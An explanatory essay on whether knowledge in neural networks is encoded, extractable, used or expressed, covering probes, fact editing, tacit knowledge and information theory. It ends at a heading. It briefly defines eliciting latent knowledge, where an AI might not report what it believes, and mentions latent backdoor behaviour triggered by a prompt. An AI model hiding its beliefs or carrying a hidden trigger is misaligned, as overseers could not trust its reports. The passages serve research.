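# Whether knowledge encoded in neural networks is latent or extractable, and relative to whom

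## What does it mean for a neural network to encode knowledge?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its rules come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and those numbers come to hold information about the world. For example, language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without storing that sentence in a list of landmarks.

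A neural network can carry information that never appears in its output, and one method may find it where another fails. Whether such knowledge counts as latent or extractable may therefore depend on who or what is trying to extract it: a small statistical model, the network itself, another network, or a person. Researchers in machine learning, philosophy and AI safety disagree about how to describe such cases.

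### One fact on its way through a language model

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which may be a word or a piece of one. During training, the model receives passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes any input, so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. The weights stay fixed after training. For each new input, or prompt, the network computes numbers called activations, which are specific to that input.

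Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", with which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the transformer, the design behind current language models. An embedding layer first turns each word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier words, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each word separately. Both modules add their results to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of research on the internals of networks. For a single word:

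h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the attention contribution, and m_ℓ is the MLP contribution. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final word, "in", into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and "Paris" has the highest probability.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where on this path a landmark's location enters. They ran a model with 1.5 billion weights three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as one that asks for the city of the Space Needle. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embedding of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one vector to its value from the normal run. Restoring the vector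 at the last word of the name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP contributions at that word brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contributions brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" edits a model's weights to test whether its MLP layers store facts. The paper treats a weight matrix W inside an MLP as a look-up table. A vector k that represents the subject goes in, and a vector v that carries the subject's properties comes out. To change where the model says a landmark is, the method searches for a new vector v\* that makes the model name a different city, then alters W so that Wk = v\* while changing the table's other entries as little as possible.

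In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used a successor of this method to edit Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They compared the model's internals before and after the edit using a fixed dictionary of 426,000 features, which are patterns of activity that tend to respond to particular topics. A feature that responds to text about the Louvre became inactive, while features for phrases like "in Rome, Italy", for Romulus and Remus, and for the papacy became active, so the edit changed much more than the name of a city. Part of the difference probably comes from the editing itself, since one of the changed features appeared in 12 of 25 edits on mostly unrelated facts, and the dictionary fits the edited model less well than the original. It is also uncertain where the fact is stored. Budding reports that Hase and colleagues, who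 replicated the 2022 work, found edits elsewhere in the network about as effective.

Prompting is the simplest way to retrieve a fact like this one. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with their answers. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as a landmark's city, from the network's activations, without changing the network itself. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. The researcher needs many landmarks, some in Paris and some elsewhere, because a probe can't learn to distinguish cities from examples that are all in the same one.

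### Four claims about the same fact

Someone who remarks that a language model "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is could have any of these in mind:

- The network encodes the fact: its weights or activations carry the information, whether or not anyone can get it out.
- The fact is extractable: a stated reader can recover it with stated access and effort. A reader is whoever or whatever does the extracting, be it a probe, a network or a person.
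- The network uses the fact: a change to the encoded information would change what the network does.
- The network expresses the fact: it gives the information in its ordinary output.

A model can encode facts without being able to answer questions about them. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) found this in models trained on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one text per person and the facts always in the same order. The models learned to reproduce these texts word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people ("What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested them on the same questions about the other half. Accuracy was at or near zero, regardless of model size or fine-tuning settings. It rose sharply when the original training text included several wordings of each biography or shuffled its sentences. Probes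 suggested that with varied text, the activations at a person's name encoded the birth date in a nearly linear form, whereas with a single fixed text, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, so the model could not retrieve it from a question that contained only the name.

A probe can extract information that the network does not use. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower has a height of", for example, a probe might well recover "Paris" from the activations at the word "Tower", even though the number that follows does not depend on the city. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can hold information from earlier processing that later layers never use, so an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To show use, a researcher has to make an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights, and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.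 If it doesn't, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Budding gives an example of a model using information without stating it. After an edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. That remark depends on the tower being in Berlin, though it doesn't name the city.

Some of these claims can be true even when the preceding one is false. For example, a network can use and express a fact for years before anyone works out how to read it from the activations.

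### Two meanings of "latent"

Latent information can mean information that a network encodes but does not express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. They asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a linear probe to score candidate answers using the models' activations. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

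In its other meaning, "latent" describes a fact in the world in relation to some party, and no neural network need be involved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable observable for an agent if it feeds directly into the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. Its historical example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. The paper is about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes even where its trainers cannot check, and it uses "latent" to mean latent for whoever asks the questions.

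Knowledge can be latent in one of these two meanings but not the other. If a model never produces "Paris" but a probe finds the city in its activations, the fact is latent in the first meaning only, because people can check it on a map. If a drone's control system reports an object's distance, which its operator has no way to measure, the distance is latent for the operator even though the system has expressed it. The first case requires a better way to extract the answer, and the second requires some reason to trust it, so a method that solves one problem may not help with the other.

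Authors often leave readers to infer from context what they mean by "latent". Friedl and colleagues observe that Christiano and colleagues, who introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), never specify whose latent variables they mean. Barez and colleagues write of "latent backdoor behaviour", meaning behaviour that lies dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt.

### What "extractable" leaves out

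*Knowledge extraction*, according to *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), is the practice of discovering what information a model's weights contain. The definition leaves open who does the discovering and by what means, and the same work goes on to note that plain prompts can miss what trained probes recover. "Extractable" is in this respect like "legible". It makes a definite claim only once four things are named:

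- the reader;
- the access, which may cover outputs only, activations as well, or weights that the reader can alter;
- the effort, such as the number of samples, labelled examples or rounds of fine-tuning;
- the form of the result, which may be a yes or no, a ranking of candidates or a complete answer.

The experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Gekhman and colleagues look like this with the blanks filled in:

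| Encoded item | Reader | Access | Effort | Form of result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography learned in one fixed wording | Person who types its opening words | Outputs | One prompt | The rest of the text | Recovered |
| The same biography | Person who asks a question | Outputs, after changes to the weights | Fine-tuning on questions about other people | Exact answer | At or near 0% |
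| Answer that the model never produces | Person who samples answers | Outputs | 1,000 samples | Stated answer | Not recovered |
| The same answer | Linear probe | Activations | Training on about 2,000 other questions | Ranking of candidates | Right answer first |

Whether a fact can be extracted depends heavily on the form of the question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a second part of *Physics of Language Models*, found that models which retrieve a stored fact well in the usual direction score almost 0% when asked to go from the attribute to the person, whatever the prompt. The reader's effort also needs a stated limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the series, reports extractable knowledge for the best of several fine-tuning settings because the aim is to measure the maximum, and a reader with a single attempt might recover less. If the reader may train something, the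 training itself may supply the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tested models only on people who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions, and Gekhman and colleagues require that the probe not be trained on the fact being tested.

The rows of the table differ in more than one column, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reader. The following invented example does. Suppose that a network represents each landmark with two activations, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and that a landmark is in Paris exactly when the two are equal. Two probes receive the same activations and the same unlimited supply of labelled landmarks, and both must output "Paris" or "not Paris".

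The first probe is linear and outputs "Paris" when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. To classify both Paris patterns correctly, it needs w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0. Added together, these give c > 0. For the two mixed patterns it needs w₁ − w₂ + c ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which together give c ≤ 0. No choice of numbers meets all four conditions, so the linear probe gets at least one pattern in four wrong however long its training lasts. The second probe can multiply its inputs. It outputs "Paris" when ab > 0 and is right every time. The city is fully extractable for the second probe and not for the first, with no change to the network, the access, the effort or the form of the result. (Whether the second probe has found the city or worked it out for itself is a dispute of its own.)

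Two people, or a person and a machine, can receive the same information even though only one of them can use it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone whose camera and laser range-finder send identical data to its control system and to a human operator. The operator sees every point the laser records but cannot interpret them, while the control system uses the same points to estimate the shape and distance of objects.

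### Whether any of this is knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "knowledge" applies to neural networks. Many hold that knowledge requires justified true belief with conceptual content, so knowing the capital of France requires some concept of France and of what a capital is. Budding acknowledges this objection and defends the weaker claim that networks have tacit knowledge, meaning that a rule not written down in the system corresponds to a common cause of its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of knowledge is generally accepted, so they use the term in its common-sense meaning.

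Experimenters mostly substitute something measurable for knowledge. On Budding's reading, Meng and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if its answer carries over to new phrasings. Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, then measure the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. This makes knowledge explicitly relative to the scoring method, so the same model can have full knowledge of a fact by one method and little by another.

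From here on, we use "knowledge" in a network to mean accurate information that the network encodes. We state separately whether a given reader can extract it and whether the network uses or expresses it. This definition leaves open whether networks have beliefs, concepts or justification, and we use stronger senses only where a named author relies on them.

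## When does a system know something that is nowhere written down in it?

A native speaker of English hears at once that "the keys to the cabinet is missing" contains a mistake. Few can state the rule it breaks, and someone who never studied grammar may lack the concepts of subject and verb needed to do so. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that such people know the grammar of their language anyway. Its rules guide what they say, even though they cannot state them. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

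The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. If a speaker has no rules written down anywhere, it is unclear why one set counts as guiding her while the others only happen to match. His objection also applies to a conclusion researchers drew from experiments that Arthur Reber described in 1989. People saw strings of letters such as "aaba" and learned from corrections which ones followed an artificial grammar. When they could state no rule but still sorted new strings consistently, researchers concluded that they knew one implicitly, although many rules fit the same sorting.

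Budding restates the problem for a neural network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might equally fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, or the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules, but the result would be one more fact about the network's behaviour and would not show what inside the network produces the answers.

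### Davies's test on a network with two answers

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 to decide whether a system knows a rule by looking at what causes its behaviour. He placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. Cyc, an expert system with a large base of written statements, has explicit knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, a system of this kind can look up "Paris is the capital of France", and the stored statement then helps cause its answer. A system merely conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs match the rule, whatever happens in between. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no statement of the rule, but its behaviour comes from an internal structure that the rule describes.

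In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, someone says a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, though the program never represents any such goal. On Davies's account, this is true as a claim about tacit knowledge only if a single part of the program produces the early queen moves in different games. If unrelated calculations happen to produce them in each game, the program conforms to the rule without tacitly knowing it.

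Budding applies Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge to an imaginary network that answers either "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about tourist sights. The network answers correctly, so it conforms to the rules about where the sights are.

The condition of *semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the names of cities do. Davies doesn't say in detail what it takes to stand for something, and he doesn't require the parts in between to have a meaning that people could put into words.

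*Causal systematicity*, the main condition, requires the network's internal processing to mirror the pattern of meaning in its inputs and outputs. All prompts about the Eiffel Tower should lead to "Paris" through one shared component, which Davies calls a causal common factor, and all prompts about the Brandenburg Gate should lead to "Berlin" through another. A network that has memorised its training examples has a separate path for each prompt. If both networks answer every prompt correctly, nobody can tell them apart from those answers alone.

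An intervention can tell them apart. Suppose that a researcher takes the component that produces "Paris" for the prompt in the first row below and sets it to produce "Berlin":

| Prompt | Answer before | Common-cause network after | Memorising network after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
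| The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré-Cœur is located in | Paris | Paris | Paris |

One change to the common-cause network alters where it places the tower, however the question is worded, but not where it places the Sacré-Cœur, whereas a change to the memorising network alters only one answer. Davies's reply to Quine is that two sets of rules that fit the same behaviour can still predict different effects of an intervention, and that the network tacitly knows the rule whose predictions turn out to be correct.

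Davies defines systematicity relative to a pattern, so the result depends on which pattern the researcher has in mind. A network might use one shared component for all Paris sights rather than a separate one for each. Editing that component would change where the network locates the Sacré-Cœur as well as the Eiffel Tower. Such a network is systematic with respect to cities but not single landmarks, although its ordinary answers are the same as those of a network with separate components.

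*Syntactic structure* is the condition that connects meaning with causes. Something has to send every Eiffel Tower prompt to the same component, and a physical process can't respond to meaning directly. Davies therefore requires a property that all these inputs share and that determines how the network processes them, such as one unit that is active whenever the prompt is about the tower. ("Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input, not to grammar.)

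### Is similarity enough?

Davies himself denied that neural networks of the kind he knew could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they did not meet the condition of syntactic structure. These networks represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context, so "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a somewhat different one in "a cup of coffee". If no single pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, nothing guarantees that those inputs engage the same component, and without a shared component there is no causal systematicity.

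Budding replies that the condition is too strict. In language models, words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so inputs about the same thing lie close together even when their vectors are not identical. She argues that this closeness is enough for the network to recognise the inputs as alike and process them in the same way.

Suppose, for example, that a network represents the subject of a prompt by two activations, x and y. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower produce (0.9, 0.2), (1.0, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1), and two about the Brandenburg Gate produce (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 1.0). All five vectors are different, but a unit that computes x − y gets 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 for the tower and −0.6 and −0.7 for the gate. If the network answers "Paris" whenever the result is positive, that unit is a common cause of all three answers about the tower. The three tower vectors also share a property in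 Davies's sense, since x is greater than y in each.

Closeness between vectors makes a common cause possible but doesn't guarantee one. Another network could treat the three tower vectors separately, with a narrow detector tuned to each. Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical paths through a language model.

The objection from varying patterns is also weaker at the input of a language model than in later layers. In most current models, a given token begins as the same vector in every prompt, before its position and the surrounding words alter it. Prompts that repeat the name "Eiffel Tower" therefore share an exact property at the input. Budding's weaker condition is needed for prompts that describe the tower without naming it, and for the later layers, where context has changed the vectors. Both cases depend on whether the network then treats the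 similar vectors as one thing, which only an experiment can show.

### What an edited fact shows about an unedited one

For such an experiment, Budding uses the work of Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model to change which city it places a landmark in. They made each edit using a single prompt, then measured generalisation (how far the new answer carries over to other wordings of the same fact) and specificity (how far answers about other things stay the same). Both would be 100% in a perfectly systematic network, and Meng and colleagues found both to be high but not perfect. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited part of the network, an MLP module, functions as a common cause, and therefore that some language models have tacit knowledge of facts.

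The experiment does not fully support this inference, because it shows only that the altered module causes the new answers in many wordings, not that the same module caused the old ones. Editing a network can create a common cause for answers that did not share one before.

Editing one layer of a transformer can change its answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" even if a different layer originally supplied "Paris". All the layers add to the same running total, so any one of them can change the answer if it pushes strongly towards "Berlin" and later layers don't cancel the push.

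In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers were about as effective. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that changing that location is necessary for the new behaviour, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits work better the more strongly other methods point to a location. They note that many studies had nevertheless used such edits to confirm where a model keeps a concept.

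More recent work has compared edited facts with learned ones directly. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting edits, uses the example of Elon Musk's birthplace. The tool converts the vector after each layer into a ranking of next words, as if that layer were the last. Before the edit, the first token related to South Africa to enter the top ten was "Cape" at layer 39, and "South" ranked first three layers later. After an edit by the method of Meng and colleagues, "Germany" ranked first as early as layer 24. *KnowledgeDebugger* puts the difference at 15 layers, but it is 18 if counted from the layer where "South" ranked first. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This example covers one fact in one model, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

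The old fact can also survive the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a sparse mask, which blocks a small part of an edited model's processing, brings back the original answers. The mask was trained on a small set of edits but also worked on facts outside that set, which suggests that many edits depend on the same small part of the processing. The paper's explanation is that edits work through the way attention retrieves facts and leave the stored associations unchanged. Current methods may therefore only be able to suppress knowledge. After such an edit, "Paris" is still encoded but no longer expressed. This would also help explain why edits often fail to spread to related facts, despite successes such as the walk past the Brandenburg Gate.

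Edited facts are also more fragile than learned ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that further training tends to remove edited facts, especially when it changes the edited layer or layers near it, while learned facts depend less on which layers the training changes. The paper hypothesizes that an edited fact is concentrated in the edited layer, whereas a learned fact is probably spread over several because the model was trained on it in many different wordings.

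Attempts to map learned facts give some support to that picture. *SCAN* (2026) traced which components contributed to the answers of two open models, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 factual prompts. The important components formed two groups, one in the early layers and one in the middle-to-late layers, and about half were at the last token. Some of these components may pass a fact along rather than store it, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that each fact is stored in one module.

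These findings are evidence against the claim that the cause of a model's answers about a landmark is located where an edit takes effect. They are weaker evidence against the claim that such a cause exists, and Budding allows that it may extend over several layers. It can't extend without limit, because the whole network is a common cause of everything it outputs. Davies's condition is a substantive requirement only if intervening on the spread-out cause changes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower without changing those about other landmarks. The 2022 edits came close to that pattern, but if the original facts survive an edit, the pattern is partly due to a cause that the editors added.

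A network with a suitable memory built into its design can come much closer to Davies's condition. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a model that reads facts from a memory divided into blocks, called experts. For each fact, one expert dominated, with a weighting of 0.93 to 0.98 across repeated training runs, and interventions on other experts left recall intact. The model also used the same expert when the fact was one step in a longer question. (To name the country where someone was born, for instance, a model might first recall the city and then the city's country.) An edit to that expert therefore changes the memory that later reasoning steps use. The paper doesn't claim that no other part of the model carries related information, but its evidence for a common cause is of a kind that the 2022 edits lacked, because it locates the cause in the unedited model and shows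 that different questions use it.

### Tacit in relation to whom?

Budding distinguishes two senses in which a rule can be tacit. A rule is epistemically tacit if observers can't read it directly off the system and have to interpret the system to identify it. It is metaphysically tacit if the structures that guide the system's behaviour can't be described in terms of meaning, even in principle.

Suppose a network has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers find the component responsible. The rule is tacit in the epistemic sense, because finding it required special tools, but explicit in the metaphysical sense, because it could have been described all along. A different network might contain a structure that causes its behaviour just as reliably but corresponds to nothing anyone could put into words. Only the second network's rule would be tacit in the metaphysical sense.

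Epistemic tacitness depends on the observer, since better tools can end it without any change to the network. Budding concedes in a footnote that metaphysical tacitness depends on an observer too, although it seems to be a fact about the network alone. Whether a structure has a description depends on the concepts available for describing it, and a structure that can't be described in everyday vocabulary may have a simple name in a technical one.

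A component in a neural network might respond to prompts about the Eiffel Tower, the frame inside the Statue of Liberty and a railway viaduct in the south of France. A tourist may see no pattern in these, but an engineer will recognise works by Gustave Eiffel and his firm, so only the engineer can say what the component represents. The component's causes and effects are the same for both observers, including whether an intervention on it changes three answers or one. However, the pattern a researcher looks for and the name they give the component depend on the observer. Davies's account needs both the causal facts and the researcher's description.

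Some philosophers would not call most of these cases "tacit" knowledge. In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) compares neural networks with Michael Polanyi's account, which holds that people know more than they can tell. Polanyi meant practical skill that a person acquires through the body and exercises with a purpose. Thalmann grants that a network has a thin form of know-how within the domain of its training. He argues that it fails Polanyi's fuller standard because it combines information through mathematical optimisation without meaning anything by it, and because being opaque is not the same as being tacit. This last point counts against any argument that a network knows a rule tacitly because nobody can read the rule. It is a weaker objection to Davies, who also requires a common cause.

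### Information that a system holds but cannot reach

A common cause can produce the right answer to one kind of question and be useless for another. Most cyclists, for example, always start a right turn by steering briefly to the left, but when asked how to turn right, most describe the opposite. In 1993, the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge in a system from knowledge available to the system. The cyclist's knowledge is in her and guides her steering, but it isn't available to her when she explains how to turn.

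The cognitive scientist David Kirsh distinguished two views of what makes information explicit. On the structural view, information is explicit if the system contains a distinct structure for it, such as a sentence in a database. On the process view, it depends on how readily the system can use the information. In 1990, Kirsh proposed that the test should be whether the system can process the information in constant time, meaning that the number of steps needed does not increase as the store of information grows.

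In a telephone book with 100,000 listings ordered by name, a reader who keeps halving the remaining pages can find any name in at most 17 comparisons. To find the name that belongs to a given number, the reader has to go through the listings one at a time, about 50,000 of them on average. With a million listings, the first task takes at most 20 comparisons and the second about 500,000. Every pairing of a name and a number is printed in the book, so the structural view counts them all as explicit. On the process view, a pairing is much closer to explicit for someone who starts from the name. Neither search takes strictly constant time, but searching by name is much faster, which is a reason to treat explicitness as a matter of degree. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) compromises between the two views by keeping a structural requirement but allowing information to be more or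 less explicit.

Using speed alone as the test of explicit knowledge also gives an odd result for language models. A model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, so it must retrieve any fact it uses to predict the next token within those layers. If quick use were enough to make knowledge explicit, facts that nobody can locate in the weights would count as explicit for the model. A person can therefore call the same fact tacit for researchers and explicit for the network without contradiction.

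In work from 1991, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that information can be accessible for some purposes and inaccessible for others. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, illustrate this with the "reverse phone books" that hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed subscribers by number. A hacker who wanted to deceive the person at a certain number could look up that person's name and use it to gain their trust. The reverse book contained exactly the same listings as the ordinary one, but it let hackers find a name from a number quickly.

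Human memory works like this too. In an example from Elga and Rayo, a man called Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and can't produce it. Elga and Rayo describe his state of mind with an access table, which lists the information available to an agent under each elicitation condition, meaning each kind of situation in which the agent has to act on what it knows. With a column added for what Jack does, his table begins like this:

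| Elicitation condition | Information accessible | What Jack does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives him the name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden | Answers "23-H"; can direct a letter addressed to her |
| Someone gives him the apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant | Cannot answer; cannot greet her by name through her door |

A plain statement of what Jack believes can't replace this table. He should be able to answer both questions if he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he doesn't. But two questions allow four combinations of success and failure, and a yes or no about belief accounts for only two of them.

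One could instead say that Jack has a memory which becomes a belief only when he recalls it. Elga and Rayo reply that this still requires the table in another form, because a full description of Jack must specify which memories he can recall in response to which questions. A description that left out his memories altogether would not explain why he can answer the question about the apartment so quickly.

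The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on invented biographies have tables much like Jack's. They retrieve an attribute when a question names the person, but almost never retrieve the person when a question gives the attribute. Asking whether such a model knows the fact is therefore ambiguous unless we specify the direction of the question, because the table has a separate entry for each direction.

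Access to information can change while the stored information stays the same. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Most readers know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, so they have the answer before they hear the puzzle but may need time to find it. On this account, solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly argues that a chess player who overlooks that a move allows an easy checkmate has a problem of access rather than ignorance, because the position and the rules already determine the answer.

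A table can also record information that conflicts from one condition to another. One of the witnesses whom Elga and Rayo imagine confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, yet helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness picks beardless men and describes a bearded one. Both could be called confused about the beard, but their tables differ in every row. The same method covers actions as well as answers. A patient with a certain kind of brain damage cannot report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she tilts it correctly as she reaches out.

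Elga and Rayo prefer to ascribe a belief to an agent when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally associate with that belief, though they don't give a threshold. They resist the rule that an agent believes whatever it can access under at least one condition. They also leave open whether an agent has one correct table or a table is a model that theorists should judge by its usefulness. A related problem is how finely to divide the conditions. A table with a separate row for every possible wording of a question would only list behaviour without explaining it, while a table with very few rows would miss cases like Jack's. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts this approach, which divides an agent's state of mind into several bodies of information, with a rival that looks to how representations are processed.

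Access tables are designed to be neutral about what happens inside an agent. Elga and Rayo count this as an advantage, because two creatures with entirely different brains can possess the same information in the same respect. It also means that access tables provide no answer to Quine, because the common-cause network and the memorising network would have identical tables for the prompts they learned. Only an intervention on their internals would distinguish them. A table also has no row for someone who reads information directly from a brain or a network, since every elicitation condition is a situation in which the agent itself acts. Even if a scanner could detect the name "Beatrice Ogden" in Jack's neurons at the moment he failed to produce it, the second row of his table would still be empty.

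## Why can the same encoding inform one reader and not another?

Comparing two readers of the same signal, such as Jack and a scanner that reads his neurons, requires a measure of how much each can learn from it. The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, does not depend on who reads the signal.

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit. The entropy of a quantity Y, written H(Y), is the average surprise before anyone observes anything. Mutual information is the amount by which an observation X lowers it:

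I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone observes X. If half the landmarks in a quiz are in Paris and half in Berlin, the city has an entropy of 1 bit. A landmark's name determines its city, so the name provides the full bit of information about the city, even to a tourist who has never heard of the Brandenburg Gate. This is because H(Y|X) depends only on the joint distribution of names and cities.

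According to the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase the mutual information between X and Y. For any function t, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A computation can lose information, for example by cutting a name down to its first letter, but a reversible computation loses none.

### Encrypted messages and preserved prompts

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it in a reasonable time. In a toy version, the message is a number from 0 to 32, and the sender cubes it and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The message 4 becomes 64 and then 31. No two messages give the same result, so the encrypted number determines the original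 and has the same mutual information as the original with anything the original could reveal.

With only 33 possible messages, a reader can try them all. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a way to reverse the calculation fast enough to be of use. Mutual information is equally high in both cases. (A cipher with a random key as long as the message is different. Its output fits every message of that length equally well, so it carries no information about the content without the key.)

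*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about language models. Suppose we give every sentence its own whole number. That number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of BERT, an early language model, but the activations are far more useful for predicting the property.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, where each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Many researchers had assumed that transformers, unlike ciphers, discard part of their input, because several of their components can turn different vectors into the same one.

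In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the weights. The parts of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They construct weights for which the two vectors differ, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore miss the thin set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that no finite number of ordinary training steps can move the weights onto it.

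The proof assumes smooth components, a limited vocabulary and prompt length, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and training steps of moderate size. An engineer could still break the result on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same final vector. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched.

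The proof also treats activations as numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer can store. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, has 4,096 activations per vector, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. A prompt of the maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, can hold more than 2 million bits. Some very long prompts must therefore share a final vector, although the tests suggest this is rare for ordinary text.

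The theorem also covers untrained networks, which makes mutual information an awkward measure of knowledge because it would show no gain from training. In a network with random weights, the activations at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in" already identify the prompt, so they have as much mutual information with the tower's city as the activations of a fully trained model.

The theorem guarantees that an answer exists, and Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, for finding it. SIPIT takes as input the vectors at every position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector, then repeats this for the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order took about 3,890 seconds,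 and an earlier method for finding prompts recovered nothing in more than 6,100 seconds.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt one position at a time takes at most about a million trials. Someone who has only the last vector can't check one token at a time, and would have to search about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts by plain trial and error. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem in GPT-2, also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently, since only one answer is correct. Although the last vector encodes the whole prompt, so far only a reader who also has the other vectors can extract the prompt.

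These results concern what activations carry about their own prompt. They don't show that a model's weights preserve its training data.

### Information for a limited reader

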